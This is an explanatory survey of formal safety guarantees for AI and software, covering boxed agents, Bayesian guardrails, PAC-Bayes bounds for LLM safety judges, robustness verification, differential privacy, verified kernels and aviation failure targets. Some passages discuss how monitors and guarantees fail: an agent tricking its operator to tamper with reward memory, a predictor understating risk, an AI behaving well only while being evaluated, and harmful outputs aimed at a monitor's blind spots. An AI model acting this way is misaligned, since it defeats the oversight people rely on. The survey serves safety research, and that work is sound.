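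BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Each session ends when the operator opens the door, and BoMAI maximizes only its reward within the current session. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that reward, so power outside the room can't increase it.

BoMAI has to learn this from experience, however, and could learn something slightly different. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell holds, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell. This theory and the correct one both fit the data as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise theories for the memory they use to predict what happens during a session, multiplying the initial weight of a theory that needs ℓ cells by β^ℓ, where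 β is between 0 and 1. They expect a theory that tracks the outside world during a session to need more memory than one that tracks only the room.

BoMAI's safety theorem mainly assumes that the true description of the world is among BoMAI's theories, and that any sufficiently accurate dangerous theory needs more memory than the true one. Then, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that there is some session i₀ after which BoMAI plans only with harmless theories.

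The theorem gives neither a value for i₀ nor a sufficiently small value of β. A smaller β probably also delays i₀, because the penalty lowers the true theory's initial weight too, so BoMAI needs more evidence to find it. Before session i₀, the theorem allows BoMAI to plan with a theory in which influencing the outside world increases reward, and a single such plan might cause a disaster.

Cohen and colleagues give a rate for exploration, meaning actions that an agent takes to learn instead of to earn reward. A human mentor chooses these actions for BoMAI, and the probability that the mentor takes over session i falls faster than 1/√i, apart from an unknown constant. They call the algorithm "not remotely tractable" and hope that designers of practical systems can reuse its safety features. Those designers would need a new theorem, since the proof relies on BoMAI considering an enormous range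 of theories about the entire world.

### Agents that explore for themselves

Without a mentor, an agent may not survive long enough for a convergence guarantee to matter. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward converges to the best available in every computable environment. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that such an agent exists, at least if it looks only a limited distance ahead.

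To be optimal in every environment, the agent can never entirely stop experimenting, because something it has stopped trying might now lead to a much larger reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that for such an agent, every event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about, assuming that no course of action keeps its reward close to the maximum forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses so much of its ability to act that it no longer can.

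This is consistent with the theorem that the agent becomes optimal, because the definition compares the agent with the best policy from its *current* position. An agent in a trap where no action helps is already doing as well as possible. The agent's performance therefore converges to the optimum partly because traps lower the optimum.

Much reinforcement learning research avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have misled people who design exploration for dangerous environments. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and, in the limit, performs at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee is much weaker than optimality, but the mentor may already know which risky actions are fatal.

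The warning is itself asymptotic, since the theorem doesn't specify when the destruction happens. It also applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. A developer can avoid it by building an agent that explores less and giving up the guarantee of optimality.

### A guardrail based on cautious theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead propose a guardrail, a separate program that checks each action before an agent takes it. The guardrail assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It then estimates the risk of an action using a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

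Bengio and colleagues prove two main bounds. The simpler one assumes that the observations are independent samples from a fixed distribution. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the theory's current probability by its predicted risk of harm, then picks the theory with the largest product. After some number N of observations, the true risk is never higher than the risk this theory predicts. The theorem gives no value for N, and Bengio and colleagues say that a convergence rate would require further assumptions about the theories.

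The other bound allows the data to depend on earlier events, as when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Its estimate is the highest risk any of them predicts. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true risk, from the first observation onward.

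This guarantee is concrete and applies immediately, but choosing α requires knowing the true theory's initial probability. If that was 2^(−1,000) and δ is 1%, α has to be below about 2^(−1,007). The guardrail may then keep very many absurd theories, and it has to block an action if even one of them predicts a high risk. The bound remains true but may be close to 1 for almost every action the agent could take.

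Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten levers, whose average rewards depend on ten hidden bits, and the machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The hidden bits have 2^10 = 1,024 settings, all equally likely at the start. The theorem therefore guarantees that the guardrail's figure is high enough at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of the time. That fraction is about 90% for α = 0.0001, but it is negative for α = 0.001, so the theorem guarantees nothing there.

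For larger values of α, the guardrail's risk estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But at these values the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, and its good overall record came from less dangerous actions. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. Even a guardrail that knew the hidden bits often let the machine explode if it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%. Taking a 10% risk on each of the 25 actions in a full game gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

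A guardrail for a real AI system could not list every theory as this one did. Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate the probabilities, and they leave open how to correct the bound for the network's errors. An agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper from the same programme, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask whether training might produce a predictor that deliberately understates risks. They prove that this is unlikely under assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, while training never rewards predictions for their effects on the world.

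The 2026 theorem measures harm by the beliefs an ideal reasoner would form from the training data, rather than by what is true. More computing power brings the predictor closer to those beliefs, but the ideal reasoner would also miss a hazard if the data contained too little information about it. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes from the theorem's scope, along with deliberate misuse. Anyone relying on the theorem would therefore still need other evidence that the data cover the hazards that matter.

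### How many examples are enough?

Another branch of learning theory gives explicit numbers for a finite amount of data. Suppose a developer chooses a model from a set H of possible models because it makes no mistakes on m examples. A model whose true error rate is above ε gets m random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such model in H looks perfect is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of models. To keep this chance below δ, the developer needs

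m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1.1 × 10^10. For an error rate of at most 0.001, the formula requires about 1.1 × 10^13 examples. Real models also make mistakes on their training examples. To keep the true error rate no more than 0.001 above the training error rate, a similar argument requires about 5.5 × 10^15 examples.

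With a million examples, the formula limits the error rate to about 11,000, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that more refined classical bounds are often vacuous too. The formula requires so much data because it must cover every model that training might have picked. If the developer instead tests a single finished model on new examples, the bound only has to cover that model, and about 3,000 examples without a mistake are enough for 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%.

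Theorists can do much better by giving the possible models different weights before they see the data, an approach known as PAC-Bayes. If the weight of a model falls by half for each bit in its description, as in Solomonoff's method, then a model with a description of L bits contributes only L·ln 2 to the formula, in place of ln |H|. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible description, but any compressed file that reproduces the model gives an upper limit. The number of parameters then matters only through the size of the file:

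| Bits needed to specify the model | Examples needed for an error rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 16 billion (a billion 16-bit parameters) | about 1.1 × 10^13 |
| 800,000 | about 550 million |
| 80 | about 58,000 |
| 0 (a single model, fixed before the test) | about 3,000 |

### Bounds that exclude something

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to calculate non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues calculated the first such bounds for pretrained language models, including models with nearly a billion parameters. To make the models compressible enough for such a bound, they restricted training to a small number of adjustable quantities, and the resulting models wrote poor text.

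*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) treats each token of the training text, rather than each document, as a data point. With so much more data, it could use less severe compression and reach non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that people use in practice. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

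The two bounds by Lotfi and colleagues limit how badly a model predicts the next token in text similar to its training data. A model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice, so even a very tight bound of this kind would not be a safety guarantee.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound a quantity closer to safety, how often a judge's verdict differs from the correct label. A judge here is a language model that decides whether another AI's answer is safe. They fine-tuned five existing judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets of 792 to 300,567 labelled examples. Only the changes made in fine-tuning count towards the description, since the original judge does not depend on these examples.

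On BeaverTails, the largest dataset, a standard fine-tuning method called LoRA needs at least 800,000 bits to describe its changes to the model. Under the simple formula above, that length alone gives an error bound of about 1.8, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. LoRA's bounds were vacuous on every other dataset too. Lamb and colleagues therefore developed a much more restricted method, which in its most compact form describes the changes to an 8-billion-parameter judge in about 80 bits. It gives error bounds of 16.9% to 22.6% on BeaverTails, depending on the judge, with 95% confidence.

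A judge that may be wrong about one answer in five is a weak safeguard. More data of the same kind would barely improve the bound, because most of the bound reflects mistakes that the judge really makes. With 300,567 examples, the short description adds only a percentage point or two to it. The restriction also reduces accuracy, since these judges' error rates on test examples were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of judges fine-tuned with LoRA.

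With a dataset this large, testing the model on held-out examples would probably give a better guarantee. If a developer set aside 10,000 examples, a standard formula would put the true error rate at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, with the same confidence and for a model of any size. The developer could then use the more accurate LoRA judge. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) also finds that the best bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from a separate test set.

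Lamb and colleagues think their method is most useful in practice when labels are scarce, because it needs no separate test set. With only 792 examples, setting aside half for testing would leave much less training data, and the test result would still have a margin of about six percentage points. Unlike a test score alone, their bounds also help explain which kinds of fine-tuning carry over to new cases.

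### When future cases differ

All of these finite-sample bounds, including the one from an ordinary test, assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. For a judge, the AI it monitors, that AI's settings and instructions, and the mix of user requests must all stay the same. Suppose a judge has a proven error rate of 0.1%, and a new trick that always fools it then spreads to 2% of requests. Its error rate rises to about 2.1%, because the 2% adds to the proven rate just as world-model error does. The proof provides no way to detect this increase.

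Solomonoff's bound and the second bound by Bengio and colleagues allow the data to change over time. But they assume that some theory with a nonzero initial weight correctly describes the changes, so that the past carries information about the future. The sequence of 2^100 ones followed by zeros meets this assumption, and the predictor still fails when the zeros begin.

An AI system could produce such a change by behaving well only while people are collecting examples, and an error rate measured in debates would have the same problem. More examples from that period would tighten the bound without making it more relevant to what the system does afterwards. Ordinary updates cause a milder version of the problem. When a developer replaces the AI that a judge monitors, Lamb and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies, and the developer has to collect and label answers from the new AI before calculating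 a new guarantee.

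## Which formal guarantees for AI and software already state their numbers?

Some existing guarantees come with explicit numbers and cover an attacker who searches for an input that causes a mistake. People have already applied them to working programs and AI models. A bound on a model's average error rate doesn't cover such an attacker, because it assumes that future cases resemble past ones.

### Proving that small changes can't alter an answer

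An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters an image's colours too slightly for a person to notice. Neural network verification tries to rule this out for a particular image. The user picks a distance r, and the verifier must either prove that the network gives the same label to every image whose colour values all lie within r of the original's, or find one that gets a different label.

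Testing can't settle this even for tiny images. An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. If each may change by at most 1, there are up to 3^3072 altered images, or about 10^1,466. A verifier therefore starts with the range of each input, calculates the range of each neuron layer by layer, and checks whether any other label could score highest.

These ranges are often too wide. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the network adds the results. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1, which the verifier can prove by treating x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases, since one neuron always outputs 0 in each. This method, called branch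 and bound, eventually settles any question about a ReLU network, but n neurons that could be either active or inactive may produce 2^n cases.

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of these cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The time limit averaged about two minutes and 20 seconds per problem, and the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using Anthropic's coding tool, solved 3,108.

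The 94% is not an estimate of how often verification would work on networks in general. The competing teams vote on which sets of problems to include, and some proposers had shrunk their networks to make verification possible. For example, the competition included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. One has only two layers and the other three, and they label about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

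One set of problems comes from networks that their developer had trained to be both accurate and easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues give these results for 10,000 test images per network:

| Image set and distance r | Network | Correct on original images | Proved correct within r | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
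| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At a distance of 2/255, the wide network is more accurate, but the verifier proves it robust in fewer cases. Depending on the undecided cases, its true robustness rate is between 60.3% and 74.6%, while the standard network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell which network is more robust.

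The guarantee covers only the chosen set of inputs, and a slightly rotated photograph usually falls outside it. Text is harder to handle than images because sentences have no obvious distance between them. One benchmark uses a separate language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers, then verifies a classifier with about 4,000 parameters on a box around several rewordings. The proof doesn't cover the language model or any rewording that the language model places outside the box.

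Verification is closer to a safety guarantee when the network's entire input is a few numbers. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs describing the aircraft's situation and about 13,000 parameters, so a verifier can check the advice across whole regions of flight conditions. A proof about the advice still doesn't show that the sensors are accurate or that the pilot will follow it.

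The verifiers can also be wrong. Agate, an early-stage tool, gave 955 incorrect or unsupported answers, partly because of a last-minute bug, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Many verifiers analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers round numbers, so an answer very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

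### Why NP-completeness has not stopped the solvers

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One part of the proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a network, and the competition includes 100 problems built this way. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Some neurons check the clauses, and others reject inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs only c + 2v hidden neurons, so a verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. No such verifier exists if P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe.

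This is an asymptotic statement about the worst case, so, like an asymptotic security proof, it guarantees nothing at any particular size. It would still hold if some verifier were fast on every network anyone will ever build.

Trained networks also differ from the hardest cases. If r is small, many neurons stay active, or stay inactive, for every allowed input. If a network has 10,000 neurons and only 20 can switch, the verifier has at most 2^20 cases to consider, about a million, instead of 2^10,000. The gap between hard worst cases and easy typical ones made the Merkle–Hellman knapsack cryptosystem insecure, but it makes networks easier to verify.

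That help can disappear if someone deliberately makes a network hard to check. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its neurons can switch, and the competition uses it to make old problems harder. Good results on ordinary networks are therefore weak evidence about networks whose designers want to hide something.

### Randomised smoothing

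Branch and bound has to follow the calculations inside a network, which is too slow for many large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this by changing the classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, runs the network on each one and returns the most common label.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for this method in 2019. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every altered image at a distance less than

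r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, that has a fraction p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.64.

The proof considers the least robust network consistent with p. Moving the image by a distance r moves the centre of the noise by the same amount. The winning label loses the most probability when the boundary between labels is flat and perpendicular to the movement. Its probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches 1/2 at the certified radius, so no network consistent with p can change its answer at a smaller distance.

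Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it by sampling. The 2019 experiments used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that each certificate was wrong. Across a million images, up to 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, developers can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. Doubling that limit without adding more noise would take about 5 × 10^14 copies. Adding noise raises the limit proportionally but makes the images harder to recognise.

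On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the 2019 method correctly classified and certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove most of the noise before classification.

A radius of 0.5 is small for such an image. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only 0.0013, or a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker could instead change a single value by half its full range. Smoothing works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs, but each certified answer requires running the network thousands of times.

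### Differential privacy

Another kind of guarantee limits what a trained model reveals about its training data. Cynthia Dwork, who had designed the lattice cryptosystem with Ajtai, introduced differential privacy with three colleagues in 2006. It compares what training would produce with and without one particular record. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

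probability of a model in S with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ,

and the same holds with the datasets swapped. This ε isn't a failure probability. It limits how much more likely one record can make any result, while δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker initially thinks it equally likely that the data includes your record or not. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can make the attacker at most this confident that it does:

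| ε | Largest change in the odds (e^ε) | Attacker's greatest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88.1% |
| 8 | about 3,000 times | 99.97% |

The bound holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other record. It needs no hardness assumption, except any used to generate the random numbers. But at ε = 8 it rules out very little.

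Developers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting how far any one example can push the model's parameters at each training step, then adding random noise to the combined change. Each step reveals a little more about the training data, so the privacy losses accumulate. The simplest theorem adds them up, so 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each give a total ε of 100, which is useless. A better theorem accounts for the losses partly canceling and gives a total of about 6.3 for the same steps, but adds one in a million to δ.

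In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues found a much more accurate way to track the total for this kind of training. In one of their examples, ε fell from 9.34 to 1.26, which lowers the bound on the attacker's confidence from 99.99% to 78%. Like Coron with full-domain-hash signatures, they improved the proof without changing the procedure.

Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10). According to Google, it performs about as well as ordinary models of similar size from five years earlier. Each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not everything the data contains about one person. If ten sequences mention the same person, the general rule for groups multiplies ε by ten. At ε = 20, the odds can change by a factor of almost 500 million, so the guarantee provides no useful protection for someone whose details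 appear on many web pages.

An auditor can test these bounds by adding a random selection of marked examples to the training data, then using the model to guess which ones were included. The auditor's success rate gives a lower limit on ε. In 2023 Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski audited an image classifier with a proved bound of ε ≤ 4 and measured a lower limit of 1.8. The real value should lie between the two, and a stronger attack or a tighter proof could narrow the gap.

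An audit can also show that a program doesn't match its proof. In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested a published implementation of private training and found, with 99.99999999% confidence, that it leaked more than its authors had claimed.

### Verified software

Software verification has the longest record of the methods here. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that its C code does only what a formal specification allows. This rules out crashes and whole classes of security flaws, provided the proof's assumptions hold. For the original proof, the developers assumed that the compiler, the hardware, some hand-written machine-level code and the start-up code were correct. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

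*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At the same rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification vastly cheaper, since language models can generate proof attempts until a proof checker accepts one.

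Ten months later, Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). They started from existing fuzz tests, which run part of a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude replaced each test with a proof that covers all inputs up to a certain size.

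EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. The proofs show that, for each one, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check written into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks, and the proof checker Rocq accepted the proofs.

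OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody could read that much, so people have to rely on the checker and examine the statements it confirms.

Those statements have several limits. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers or personal computers use. They assume that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, that all its code is in one file, and that Linux behaves as modeled. A library can pass and still contain bugs in code that no entry point reaches. It can also pass while returning wrong results that no assertion catches, such as a decompression library that always returns an empty file.

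OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a data compression method, follows the format's published standard. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. The proofs for repaired programs don't apply to the old versions that people may still run.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what the companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86, the processor design used in most servers. This brings the modelled computer closer to the real one, but software outside a proof can still fail. On the blog kirancodes.me, a researcher describes fuzz testing a different, verified version of zlib. The bugs found were in an unverified parser and in the supporting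 software of Lean, the language used for the proofs.

### How the guarantees compare

The numbers measure such different things that nobody can rank these guarantees by strength:

| Guarantee | Property | Numbers | Systems | Outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network verification | Same answer for all inputs in a stated set | 94% of 3,373 problems solved | Up to 138 million parameters in the competition, not all verified | Inputs outside the set |
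| Randomised smoothing | Same answer for all images within a radius | 71% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 | Large image classifiers | Larger changes, and a small chance of a wrong certificate |
| Differential privacy | One record has little effect on the model | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10) | One billion parameters | Facts repeated in many records |
| seL4 | Code follows its specification | No violations allowed | 8,700 lines of C | Hardware faults, mistakes in the specification |
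| No-crash proofs | Program exits normally | Every input under 64 MB | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Wrong results, other processors, several threads |

The software proofs describe the outside world explicitly, which is feasible because a program interacts with it through machine instructions and a limited set of requests to the operating system. The guarantees about neural networks mostly do not describe it. A robustness proof holds no matter who altered the image, and a differential privacy bound holds no matter what the attacker already knows. Neither needs a world model like those in the guaranteed-safe AI proposals, because neither covers what happens after the model produces its output.

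Harm from a general-purpose AI depends largely on what happens after it produces an output. A language model could be trained with differential privacy at ε = 2, run on a verified kernel and use only libraries proved never to crash, yet still give a reader dangerous instructions. None of those proofs covers the output's effect on the reader, so adding more of them wouldn't bound the probability of harm. No published guarantee bounds that probability for a general-purpose system.

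But they can block particular routes to harm. A verified kernel can stop an AI agent from opening files it has no permission to read, however capable the agent is, as long as the hardware works as modelled and people have set the permissions correctly. ARIA chose this kind of problem when it moved its programme towards cybersecurity. The kernel can't determine whether messages the agent is allowed to send are harmful.

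## What must a safety guarantee state before it can be relied on?

Someone deciding whether to rely on a guarantee needs to know more than that its proof is correct, since correct proofs have covered systems that were insecure at the sizes people used. The guarantee should state eight things:

1. The probability of failure, and the period or number of uses it covers. A one-in-a-million chance of failure may be acceptable for a year of use, but not for each action of a system that takes millions of actions a day.
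2. The resources it assumes, for both the attacker and the defender. A theorem about debate is little help if nobody can afford to train the debaters it describes.
3. Every constant, or the size at which the bound starts to exclude something. Otherwise readers can't distinguish a method that works on a laptop from one that needs 2^131071 variables.
4. Which quantity has to grow, and whether engineers can change it. ML-KEM's designers raise the rank and leave the degree alone, so a theorem about growing degrees is of limited use to them.
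5. How much each step of the proof loses. If one step loses a factor of 2^20 and the next 2^30, a 128-bit assumption supports only 78 bits of security.
6. Whether failures are random or chosen. A 1% error rate is much more dangerous if an attacker, or the AI itself, can choose which answers are wrong.
7. Its assumptions, in a form that other people can test. "The world model is adequate" gives a tester nothing to refute, whereas "its predictions are wrong at most once in 100,000 steps" does.
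8. A margin for error and a plan for replacement. One new attack cost HAWK-512 at least 42 bits of security, so a scheme with a 20-bit margin would have fallen below its target.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft designers have worked with explicit failure targets since the 1960s. In its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that any failure condition that would kill two or more people should have an average probability of about 10^(−9) per flight hour or less. The FAA accepts calculated values up to three times higher.

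The figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from faults in aircraft systems. They therefore wanted at most one accident from system faults in ten million flight hours. Checking the total for every design would have been impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10^(−9) per flight hour.

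The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet. If the aircraft had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would suffer about nine catastrophic accidents. If a developer quotes "one in a billion" for an AI system, readers can't work out the total risk unless they also know how many kinds of failure the figure covers and over what period.

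The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and engineers must treat several failures as one unless they can show that the failures are independent. Under that rule, two copies of a language model that check each other's work would probably count as one component, because they share weaknesses. Even a calculated probability of 10^(−9) is insufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

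The FAA's guidance leaves out some of the hardest problems for AI. It excludes sabotage from the external events that designers must consider, so the famous figure covers only accidents. The FAA also doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of mistakes by crews or mechanics, so designers have to rely on specialists, simulators and test flights. A bound on harm from a general-purpose AI would depend much more on what people do.

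### Why testing cannot establish such rates

To be 95% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure. With 10,000 copies running day and night, that would take 34 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times stricter, a 10^(−9) chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before one failed.

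Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether developers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

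Redundancy can also lower the calculated failure rate, but almost all of the added reliability comes from assuming that failures are independent. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low rates.

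AI developers assume that a model's failures and a monitor's failures are independent if they multiply the model's failure rate by the rate at which the monitor misses failures. Suppose a model produces a harmful output once in 10,000 uses and a monitor misses 1% of harmful outputs. If the assumption holds, a harmful output gets through once in a million uses. If the model produces only the kinds of harmful output that the monitor misses, one gets through every 10,000 uses, as often as it would without the monitor.

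Testing is more useful for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their target falls from over a million years to about 16 months. An AI that makes one important decision a day might benefit in the same way, but only if the tests resemble real use and someone can tell whether each answer is right. People can't judge the answers to the questions that debate is meant to settle without help.

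Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly found that even a combination of testing, redundancy and good engineering practice often fell short of the stated targets by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that this was still true. Faster computers had allowed much longer simulated tests, but testers then had to worry whether the simulation was accurate and whether the program that judged the results was correct.

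They also clarified that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. For that reason, they had never proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although other authors had often credited them with one.

Littlewood and Strigini would have put more emphasis on confidence in the claim itself if they had rewritten the 1993 paper. Doubt about a proof adds to the risk, just as world-model error does. If one proof in 100 is faulty, and systems with faulty proofs fail with probability 10^(−3), the overall risk is at least 10^(−5), however small the proven figure is. Nobody knows whether one in 100 is realistic. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

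Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect oppose putting probabilities on design faults because they think it wastes resources and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. If a calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system, they count that as a benefit. When developers can't demonstrate that they have met a target, society can openly accept a less demanding one, at least at first, or decide not to use the system. Either seems better than keeping an impressive target and accepting weaker evidence for it.

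### Criticism of AI safety cases

A safety case is the natural place for a developer to combine a bound with evidence for its assumptions. But *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the main claim is often a yes-or-no statement such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk", which developers often cannot support without qualification. Readers can't tell from such a claim how much doubt remains.

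In 2024 the UK's AISI wrote that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. It also wrote that researchers disagree widely about how practical asymptotic and formal proofs are. A survey of researchers in the field, *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, found that they also disagreed about whether safety cases would do much to make advanced AI safer.

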